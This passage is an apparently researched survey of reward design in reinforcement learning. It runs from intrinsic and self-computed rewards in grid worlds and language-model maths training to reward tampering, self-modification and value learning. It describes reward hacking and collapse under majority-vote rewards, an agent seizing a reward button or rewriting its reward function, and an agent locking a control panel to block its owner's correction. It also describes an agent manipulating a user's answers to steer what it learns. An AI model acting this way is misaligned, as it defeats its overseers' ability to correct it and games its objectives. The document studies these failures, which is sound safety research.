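Researchers still develop methods that preserve the optimal policy. *Potential* functions depend on states, but a designer may want to reward actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) adjusts such rewards so that an agent that has finished learning still acts optimally for the original reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two rewards for language models that solve problems step by step. Only the reward for a correct answer is necessary for an optimal policy, but the reward for the right format guides the model while it learns.

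*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to test rewards found by search. The agents had to find keys, open doors and pick up objects in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward gave the agent four "needs", which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, or operating a door or box. Twelve numbers set how strong these needs were and how they changed. The agents always received the task reward as well, unlike those in the 2009 experiments.

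Metoyer scored each candidate reward by the average success rate during training on two tasks. One search tried 120 random candidates, and the other used CMA-ES, which concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well. On a third task that the search had not used, the CMA-ES winner beat the task reward alone, the winner of the random search and a standard novelty bonus. These results support the claim that a limited learner can benefit from rewards for intermediate events.

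The gain was modest in absolute terms. The agents solved the third task in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents with a hand-designed reward for finding the key and opening the locked door solved it in all 20. The search scores were also too high. The top CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search but 0.587 with fresh random seeds, probably because the search had selected it partly for luck. On the two training tasks, the final CMA-ES winner had no clear advantage over the random one.

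A small change to the environment then reversed the benefit. Metoyer added a free action that reset all of an agent's needs and so triggered the reward for relieving them. Metoyer retrained agents with the winning reward, and their average success rate on one of the training tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the rate for agents trained on the task reward alone. The search could not have selected against this shortcut, because its environments did not include the action.

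An earlier experiment by Metoyer shows that a learner can fail at a task even when the best policy under its reward would solve it. A hand-designed reward for relieving needs could add at most 0.75 to an episode's return, however often the agent reset its needs, so the best policy must solve the task if solving it brings a total return above 0.75. The PPO agents nevertheless learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task. A learner's limits are a reason to add rewards, but they also make the effect of those rewards harder to predict.

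### The same numbers from outside

All these experiments compare rewards with different contents, and none compares the same reward computed inside and outside the agent. Where the reward is computed would make no difference to the Q-learning agents, because Q-learning uses the reward in the same way in both cases.

The birds use the reward function to compare plans, so they need more than the reward for their latest step. The hidden-worm task has at most 36 different observations and five actions, so a computer outside the bird could send it a list of 180 rewards at every step, updated for what the bird had done recently.

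An outside computer could calculate the birds' penalty for errors in their own models, although such a penalty seems to be a stronger case for computing the reward inside the agent. The models consist of counts of past observations and actions, so a computer with the same records could reproduce both the models and their errors. For a large neural network, it would be easier to measure the errors inside the agent, or to have the agent send them out, than to reproduce them outside. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, likewise allow for rewards from other agents, who see only the learner's behaviour, and for rewards from mechanisms that monitor its internal workings.

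Sorg and colleagues use "internal" in their title for the reward that the agent tries to maximise, as opposed to the objective by which the designer judges the agent. The word can mislead, because such a reward may still come from outside the agent. For example, a teacher who wants a good concert later may praise a pupil for practising scales. The praise differs from the teacher's objective, but it comes from outside the pupil.

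## Experiments with systems trained on rewards they compute themselves

If a teacher's praise were a standard reinforcement learner's only reward for practising scales, the learner would soon stop practising once the teacher left the room. Researchers have tried to replace the missing reward with one the learner computes itself, in small simulations and, especially since 2025, in language models.

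### After the caregiver leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner and a caregiver in a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. The learner can turn on the spot without penalty, but moving forward carries a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, and leaves after 6,000 episodes.

A standard agent learned to reach the square while the caregiver was present, but its performance quickly fell to zero once the caregiver was gone. Moving forward now brought only a penalty, so staying put was the best policy under the rewards the agent still received.

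Another agent stored the caregiver's rewards and trained a neural network to predict them from the state and action. After the caregiver left, the agent used the predictions as its reward and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. The method also worked when the caregiver gave the reward only if a second agent reached the square, which required the learner to first move a boulder out of the second agent's way.

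To test generalisation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Without a caregiver, an agent that kept learning from its internal reward did better than one that stopped learning. It did not differ significantly from an agent that still received the caregiver's real rewards (p = 0.32), although ten runs could easily miss a modest difference. The reward transferred more easily than the behaviour because the network only had to predict the reward for a single step, while the policy had to get a whole route right.

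The results were worse when the network had seen only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose, but the agent reached the square less often. In one example, it moved in a loop that the network mistakenly rewarded. With nobody there to correct the network, further training made the agent better at exploiting the mistake.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

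Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their agent to language models trained on human feedback. In that method, people read pairs of responses and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores. The reward model takes the place of the raters, as the internal network took the place of the caregiver.

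Optimising hard against a fixed reward model goes wrong because the search finds answers that the model wrongly scores highly. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers between 0 and 10, but gives a 12 to an odd kind of worthless answer that makes up one in a thousand. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers will get a worthless one about 1% of the time, but will almost certainly get one when picking from 10,000. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring answers more common, so worthless answers that were rare when people gave their ratings can become the most common kind.

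Designers usually limit the search by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. They can also collect new ratings of the trained model's answers.

### Language models without an answer key

To train a language model on maths problems, researchers often let a program compare its final answers with an answer key. The model writes several responses to each problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Several teams kept this procedure but replaced the answer key with a reward that needs no correct answers:

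- Majority vote: a response gets 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the model's own responses, and 0 otherwise.
- Self-certainty: a response gets more reward the further the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) are from an even spread.
- Entropy: a response gets more reward the less uncertainty there is in the model's probabilities.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and 0.51 if it gives one a probability of 0.9. The value doesn't depend on which token is correct. In related work on "self-rewarding" language models, the model provides feedback on its own responses, mostly to open-ended instructions.

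Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, compared the answer key with self-certainty and a vote. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 7,500 competition maths problems. These are its scores, as percentages:

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting what code does (CRUXEval-O) |
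|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on the vote gave almost the same maths results as training on the answer key. Training on self-certainty did slightly worse on maths but clearly better on code, even though the training problems contained no code. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to longer, more detailed reasoning. Self-certainty depends on every token in a response, whereas the other two rewards depend only on the final answer.

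*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the majority vote to the test questions themselves, without showing the model the correct answers. The model wrote 64 responses to each question for the vote. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, the model improved almost as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers to the same questions.

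In a test on another competition, a smaller Qwen model's final accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of its original majority vote, so it had done more than memorise its first votes. The votes it learned from improved as its responses improved.

### Longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for longer and tested it on problems outside the training set. On two of the three training sets, MATH and older AIME problems, training on the vote worked roughly as well as training on the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model at first improved as fast as with the answer key, but its test scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained with the answer key kept improving.

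By step 1,200, the model trained on votes answered every question with some incoherent text followed by "1". Its reward had risen sharply as its accuracy collapsed. Always giving the same answer maximizes reward under a majority vote, because every response then agrees with the majority. Training for more than two passes through MATH also led to a collapse, as did training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

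The model did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest it quickly settled on one answer for each problem, after which all its responses earned the same reward and training had almost no further effect. With thousands of problems, giving the same answer to every problem may be easier to learn than giving each its own answer. This could also explain why Zuo and colleagues saw stable training on small test sets.

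Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. The second was to stop early, using correct answers to 1% of the problems to detect when accuracy peaked. This brings back a small amount of external information. The third was to take the votes from the original model once and keep them as fixed labels, which gave similar scores to updated votes and made training more stable.

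Zhao and colleagues trained a model using self-certainty, a measure of a model's confidence in its output, as the reward. When they calculated self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward, but its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when they used the current model to calculate self-certainty instead.

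The two results are compatible because the teams froze different things. With a fixed list of answers, a learner can earn the reward for each question only by giving the listed answer. A frozen scoring model also has to judge texts unlike any it has seen, so a learner can look for texts that the model overrates. The internal network in the grid has the same weakness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that updating the self-certainty reward did not always keep training stable. They tracked scores on MATH500 for several models:

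| Model | Before training | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Their tables include no scores from training with an answer key, so they show the rise and fall but not how it compares with external reward. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the same training problems and batch size as Zhao and colleagues, but their best score was 58.3, compared with Zhao's 61.2, so the method's stability must depend on something besides the reward rule.

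The two teams also got different results with entropy as the reward. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, training on entropy or on random rewards led to a collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that an entropy reward raised Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score from 59.1 to 79.8 after 60 steps, but training Qwen2.5-3B with the same reward had led to a collapse by step 40.

Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that self-certainty and entropy rewards both make a model's outputs less varied. They think this helps at first, because the untrained models often keep checking a correct answer until they run out of space, but later makes models settle on their first idea. As evidence, they report that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer. However, the frequency of these words is only loosely linked to accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score fell by 7 points between steps 40 and 80, but the words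 were equally common at both points.

### What a self-computed reward can add

The answer key contains facts that the model may not have. The vote, self-certainty and entropy depend only on the question, the model's weights and the random choices it makes while writing. If A is the correct answer, R the reward, x the question and θ the weights, then

I(A; R | x, θ) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who had the question and the weights, and unlimited time to analyse them, would learn nothing more about the answer from the reward. More training does not change this, because the new weights depend only on the old ones, the questions and more random choices.

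*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different inequality, which states that the vote reward carries no more information about the true reward than the response does. This is true of any reward, including one from an answer key, because for a given question the response already determines whether it is correct. The inequality is therefore not a reason to prefer other rewards to voting. The paper's stronger criticism is that a vote discards everything except the most common answer, which may be a systematic mistake.

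A reward that adds no information can still improve a model that has limited computation per response. The answer to a maths problem follows from the question, so in principle a model could work it out without an answer key. The model cannot compare 64 responses within a single response, but training on the comparison stores some of the result in its weights. This doesn't help when the model lacks necessary information. If it has to estimate a room's temperature without a thermometer reading, comparing 64 guesses gives no better an estimate than making one.

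A small example shows how a vote sharpens what is already there. In an update rule that Zhang and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that each update doubles the weight of a rewarded answer, and that the model's most common answer is wrong:

| | Correct answer | Common mistake | Other answers |
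|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| After two updates with a vote | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| After two updates with an answer key | 57% | 29% | 14% |

If the correct answer had started at 50%, the majority vote and the answer key would have given identical rewards. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in real training, too, the vote is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Its method tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often that answer changes. *SelectTTRL* (2026) leaves the vote unchanged and selects which questions to train on.

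*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and adds a tool-based check that can correct it. A tool gives the model more computation if it only does arithmetic, and new facts if it reads a thermometer or a reference book.

A learner that computes its own reward can still learn new facts. Version B of the heating agent computes its own reward but gets new information from its thermometer every minute. The agent in the five-obstacle grids also supplied its own reward, and it learned by moving around which routes were blocked, but it could not have learned that the caregiver now preferred a blue square.

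It also does not matter whether a diagram shows the reward coming from the agent or the environment. Zuo and colleagues write that "the environment then provides a reward", although this reward is a count of the model's own answers. An answer key, by contrast, would contain facts that the model lacked even if it were stored on the same computer as the model.

### Testing the argument against the results

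If self-computed rewards mainly sharpen what a model has already learned, they should help less with questions that require facts the model lacks. Zuo and colleagues tested six models on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on votes raised MATH-500 scores by 7 to 40 points but changed GPQA scores by only −1.4 to +4.9 points. This fits the prediction, but GPQA's format could also explain it. Each question has only four options, so wrong responses are more likely to match and win the vote.

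Zuo and colleagues say that votes work on hard maths problems partly because the wrong answers vary. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. For example, ten responses might contain the correct answer once, one wrong answer twice and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote then wrongly rewards two responses and wrongly gives the correct one 0, but it correctly gives 0 to the other seven.

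The 92% figure overstates how good the rewards are. When the vote picks a wrong answer, every response that earns a 1 is wrong, and training makes those responses more likely. The model probably improved because it learned from the problems on which the vote was right, and because what it learned carried over to other problems.

Training also seems to help less on harder problems. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn from the hardest problems.

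Before training, the model did worse on the easiest level than on the middle one, where it scored 36.3%, so something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,072, and training shortened them to an average of 624. Some of the gain may have come from learning to stop and state an answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect directly by counting Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on MATH500 whether or not they were in the required format:

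| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but according to its own breakdown, that is the number of wrong answers.) In the first 20 steps, the model solved no more problems than before, and its official score rose only because it got better at following the required format. The prompt specified this format, so the model needed no answer key to learn it.

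The model's family and earlier training explain other differences that the reward rule cannot. These are scores on MATH-500 before and after training on votes, from Zuo and colleagues:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 52.4 | 57.8 |

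The models started with similar scores and trained on the same kind of reward, but one gained 37 points and another only 5. The Qwen model was the only one in this table not already trained to follow instructions, so it may have had more room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues tested how this earlier training affected results by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. The mixtures whose outputs varied most at the start improved when trained on self-certainty, while those closer to the instruction-trained model hardly did. Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because two base models also differed from each other. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math kept improving for 80 steps, while Qwen2.5-3B declined after 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the maths model's extensive training on mathematics.

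Saying that training brought out what a model "already encoded" risks circularity if the only evidence is that the model improved. A fairer test would also train each model with an answer key. If Ministral's score rose by only 5 points with the key, the same as with the vote, the limit would lie in the model, whereas a rise of 30 points would mean that the vote was the limit. Zuo and colleagues report this comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the two rewards gave similar results.

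Training with an answer key may also do more to make a model reliable on problems it can already solve than to teach it to solve new ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Yue and colleagues that such training makes a model more likely to be right on a single attempt, but not more likely to be right at least once in many attempts. This would explain why training on self-computed rewards can work as well as training with a key at first. The two differ on problems where every response is wrong. The key then gives every response a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO, whereas a vote among the responses rewards the most common wrong answer.

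## Judging plans by the future signal or by the present function

The language models in these experiments could raise their reward only by changing their answers. A more capable agent might also be able to change the program that computes the reward. Whether it would gain by doing so depends on how it compares its plans.

### Dewey's two rules

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey compares two rules for choosing an action. Under both rules, the agent considers every history h that could result from an action a by some final step m, and estimates its probability, P(h | past, a). A reward maximiser then picks the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from the present step k onwards:

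Σ P(h | past, a) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

The rewards here are numbers that the agent predicts it will receive. An observation-utility maximiser replaces their sum with a utility function U that scores the whole history:

Σ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

Suppose the heating agent again starts at 17 °C, and plans ten minutes ahead with a function that returns 1 for each minute that ends at 20 °C. The agent can also edit its own code, and could instantly replace the function with one that always returns 1. It compares two plans:

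| Plan | Temperature at the end of each minute | Sum of the numbers it will receive | Score under the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room and leave the function alone | 18, 19, then 20 eight times | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the function and leave the heater off | 17 ten times | 10 | 0 |

An agent that follows the first rule chooses the rewrite, while one that follows the second chooses heating if U counts the minutes at 20 °C. The second agent can predict equally well that the new function would return ten ones, but the rewrite scores zero under U because that plan contains no warm minutes. The numbers are the same in version A if the agent can seize the box on the wall and make it send a 1 every minute.

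Dewey concludes that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards. People want other things, so he expects the agents' goal to often conflict with theirs.

### A reward box inside the agent

Moving the function from the wall into the agent's code does not change the table. An agent in version B computes its own reward, but it will still choose the rewrite if it predicts what the function will return and tries to maximise that. An agent in version A that has the manual for the box can apply the box's present rule to the temperatures it predicts, and if it does, it will leave the box alone.

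In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make this point with a thought experiment. Programmers have a button that rewards an agent when it does something they like. A capable enough agent will try to take control of the button, since this brings more reward than working out what the programmers want. It may behave well during training and seize the button later. The programmers could instead build the button into the agent as a box that issues rewards. They could make the box smart enough to work out which rewards people would want to give, and have it punish any attempt to modify it. But an agent that aims for high output from the box still has a reason to get around these defences.

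Alternatively, the agent can run each plan's predicted outcome through the box before acting. The current box then gives a low score to the plan to hack the box. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that changing how the agent scores plans removes its motive to hack the box, whereas a capable reward maximiser works against every added safeguard.

Calling the score a utility is not enough to bring about this change. As Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, points out, a utility function can simply return the rewards the agent receives. An agent with such a function would give a plan to seize the wall box a score of 10, even under the second rule. The present function protects the room's temperature only if it scores the temperature. (If it scores thermometer readings, the agent can still gain from false ones.)

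A commenter on Heinisch's post objects, as Curt Welch does, that any such machine will tamper with the number it maximises if it can. But under the second rule, that number is the score the agent gives each plan before acting, and rewriting the function later cannot raise a score already computed.

### Three ways to value self-modification

An agent that rewrites its function also changes how it will act later, which the two rules leave in the background. Everitt and colleagues include this effect in their 2016 paper on self-modification. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. They distinguish three ways to value a plan:

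- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that its modified self will choose the later actions.

Suppose the heating agent turns on the heater in the first minute and, at the same time, either keeps its function or replaces it with one that always returns 1. If it replaces the function, every later action earns the same reward, so the agent has no further reason to heat. Assume it then switches the heater off.

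| Agent | Score for keeping the function | Score for rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing a utility function that returns 1 for every input is an optimal policy, because no other policy can have a higher value. Their example is a chess program that sends its moves as text and discovers that the interface also accepts a command to reset its utility function. In the worst case, such an agent then acts only to survive and keep receiving high scores, and may be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

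An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so an optimal policy may or may not include the modification. The danger is that the agent could damage itself by accident. For example, a robot that does not understand that its program runs on a circuit board has no reason to keep the board dry.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still change its code, for example to make it run faster, but it will not make changes that it expects to worsen its actions. The designer therefore does not have to add penalties for self-modification to the utility function, and such penalties could rule out useful changes too. The theorem covers only situations that the agent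 reaches. A later version might act badly in other situations, but those never occur.

The result depends on the agent correctly predicting what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues assume it can, and name learning about the effects of self-modification as a next step. By their definition, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself. If the rover judges the future by its present function but does not foresee the damage, it is no safer than an ignorant agent.

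The realistic rule also helps when somebody else changes the function. In an example from the comments on Heinisch's post, an agent chooses A or B twice, and knows that its utilities will change between the two choices:

| Choices | Utility now | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | −1 |
| A, B | −1 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent chooses A first because it expects to choose A again and get 10. After its utilities change, it prefers B and chooses that instead, but A followed by B is worth −1 by its original utilities. A realistic agent foresees that it will choose B the second time whatever it does first, so it starts with B and gets 1.

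Heinisch's own proposals show how easily a utility-based design can turn out hedonistic. The post replaces the reward in AIXI with a utility function that may change over time, and considers three agents. The first uses its current function throughout, the second scores each moment with the function it has at that moment, and the third scores everything with the function it will have at the end. Heinisch rejects the first because it plans for opportunities it will predictably not take, and the third because it wireheads whenever it can. But Heinisch expects even the second to sometimes accept the "Simpleton Gambit", a hypothetical offer of maximum utility forever in return for always taking the same default action. It accepts if its present function rates the loss as smaller than the later gain. A commenter then suggested an agent that judges later choices by its present function. This agent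 corresponds to the realistic one.

Tyler, who had recommended Dewey's paper in the newsgroup, doubted that reward maximisers and utility maximisers must behave differently when they adjust their own brains. He thought their behaviour would depend on what they then believed their purpose was. Neither kind knows why its designer gave it its goal system, so either might or might not wirehead.

The 2016 results partly support Tyler, since an agent with a utility function may value plans in any of the three ways. But if the designer has programmed the realistic rule, the agent's beliefs about its purpose don't affect the comparison. The heating agent would score the rewrite at 0 even if it believed its designer had built it to collect ones. Tyler's doubt has more force when nobody has specified how a system should value changes to itself.

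### The present function and correction by the owner

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to reward functions, under the name current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function). It traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let Sₜ be the state at step t and Θₜ the version of the reward function in place at that step. A standard agent at step k tries to maximise

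R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

whereas an agent that optimises its current reward function tries to maximise

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Future states still count, but every term now uses the function from step k. This removes the agent's reason to make its function more generous. It can also give the agent a reason to keep a function that the agent's owner wants to correct.

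Suppose the owner of the heated room decides that 18 °C would be better and will replace the function after minute 5. The agent could spend the first minute locking the control panel, which would prevent the change but delay the heating. If it doesn't lock the panel, the room is at 20 °C at the end of minutes 3, 4 and 5, and then the corrected agent lets it cool. If it locks the panel, the room is at 20 °C at the end of every minute from 4 to 10.

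| | Leave the panel open | Lock the panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the present function would give | 3 | 7 |
| What an agent that ignores the coming change expects | 8 | 7 |

An agent that takes the change of function into account locks the panel. One that ignores the change considers only the minute that locking would take, so it leaves the panel open. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* calls these agents "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the change of plan that follows a change of function. They correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of the 2016 paper, but here the ignorant agent has the advantage of leaving the panel open.

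The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The owner wants only diamonds in the goal area, but the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the owner, the function is corrected. Two further squares let the agent switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. The optimal behaviour for each design is as follows:

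- A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- A TI-considering agent stays away from the owner and the two squares, and collects rocks.
- A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the owner or use the squares, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

The last agent doesn't seek the correction or protect its function from accidents. It may also waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and then removing them once the function has changed. A designer therefore has to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its function or that the owner can change it. The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the function, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may take them into account. This makes sense because SARSA bases each update on the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning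 uses the action that looks best.

The claim that a TI-considering agent has an incentive only to preserve its reward function rests on three assumptions. First, the function must not directly affect the world. If other agents can read it, for instance, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function must carry no information about future events, because the agent might otherwise tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction. Third, the function must score states of the world, not the reward functions the agent will have later. For a TI-ignoring agent, only the first and third assumptions are necessary.

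### Agents that learn their utility function

Dewey's own proposal is a value learner, an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats its experience as evidence about it. It picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P₁(h | past, a) × [Σ P₂(U | h) × U(h)]

The outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner sum over possible utility functions. P₁ contains the agent's predictions about the world. P₂ gives the probability of each utility function given a history, so the designer must specify what counts as evidence about which one is right.

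Suppose the heating agent treats it as equally likely that the owner wants 18 °C or 20 °C, and each minute at the right temperature is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its best plan is to heat to 18 °C and stay there, which is worth 10 with probability ½, or 5 on average. If it spends the first minute asking, it can then get 9 if the answer is 18 °C and 7 if the answer is 20 °C, for an average of 8, so it asks.

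This calculation scores each history with the beliefs the agent would have after hearing the owner's answer. If the agent used its present beliefs, asking would never seem worthwhile. The second set of beliefs would give each temperature a probability of ½ whatever the owner said, so asking would only waste a minute. But the rule for updating those beliefs, P₂, stays fixed while the agent compares plans. A plan to rewrite P₂ therefore gains nothing, for the same reason that rewriting U gained nothing before.

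The agent can still influence the evidence. Suppose it asks, "Eighteen would be fine, wouldn't it?", and the owner always agrees. If P₂ treats the answer as good evidence, this plan is worth 9, while asking the honest question is worth 8. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more drastic version, in which an agent gives people a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug, because this preference is easier to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) attributes this problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn others and whether it tries to manipulate the process.

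### When the agent can steer what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They value a policy by the expected reward under whichever function the agent will have learned by the end, which has the same form as Dewey's rule for value learners. They define two properties of a learning process:

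- It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it.
- It is unriggable if no policy changes the average of the reward functions the agent expects to learn.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. Each function still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap them, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

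Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. They turned this into a small grid, where reaching some money is worth 10 to a banker and reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move has a penalty of 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives each career a weight of ½.

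They trained Q-learning agents in four settings, and compared each with a "counterfactual" agent whose reward function is the one it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. They took her answer as the correct one. The table gives the scores of the best policies:

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
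|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

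In the first two settings, the agent learns in advance what each parent will say, and the process is riggable. In the first, it walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because its reward function is settled only when it hears her say "banker". Going straight to the money would be better under either the banker or the doctor reward function. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. The third process is unriggable, since either parent is equally likely to give either answer. But if the parents disagree, the agent's choice of whom to ask determines its career. Only the fourth process is uninfluenceable.

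The experiments use a tiny grid and a learning rule chosen to expose these problems, so they don't show how often the problems would arise elsewhere. But ordinary Q-learning found these policies because they scored highest, without the agents needing any ability to deceive anyone.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to maximise whatever reward function somebody puts in an envelope in the next hour. The agent can write that reward function itself. If the task instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own. It then has to estimate what would have happened in its absence.

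*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes another approach, direct learning, which treats the user's intended reward function as a fixed unknown and everything the user does as evidence about it. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the owner as soon as possible if it trusts the owner's information. Both approaches give the agent a reason to seek information, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Direct learning also requires the designer to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended function. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made in the agent's absence.

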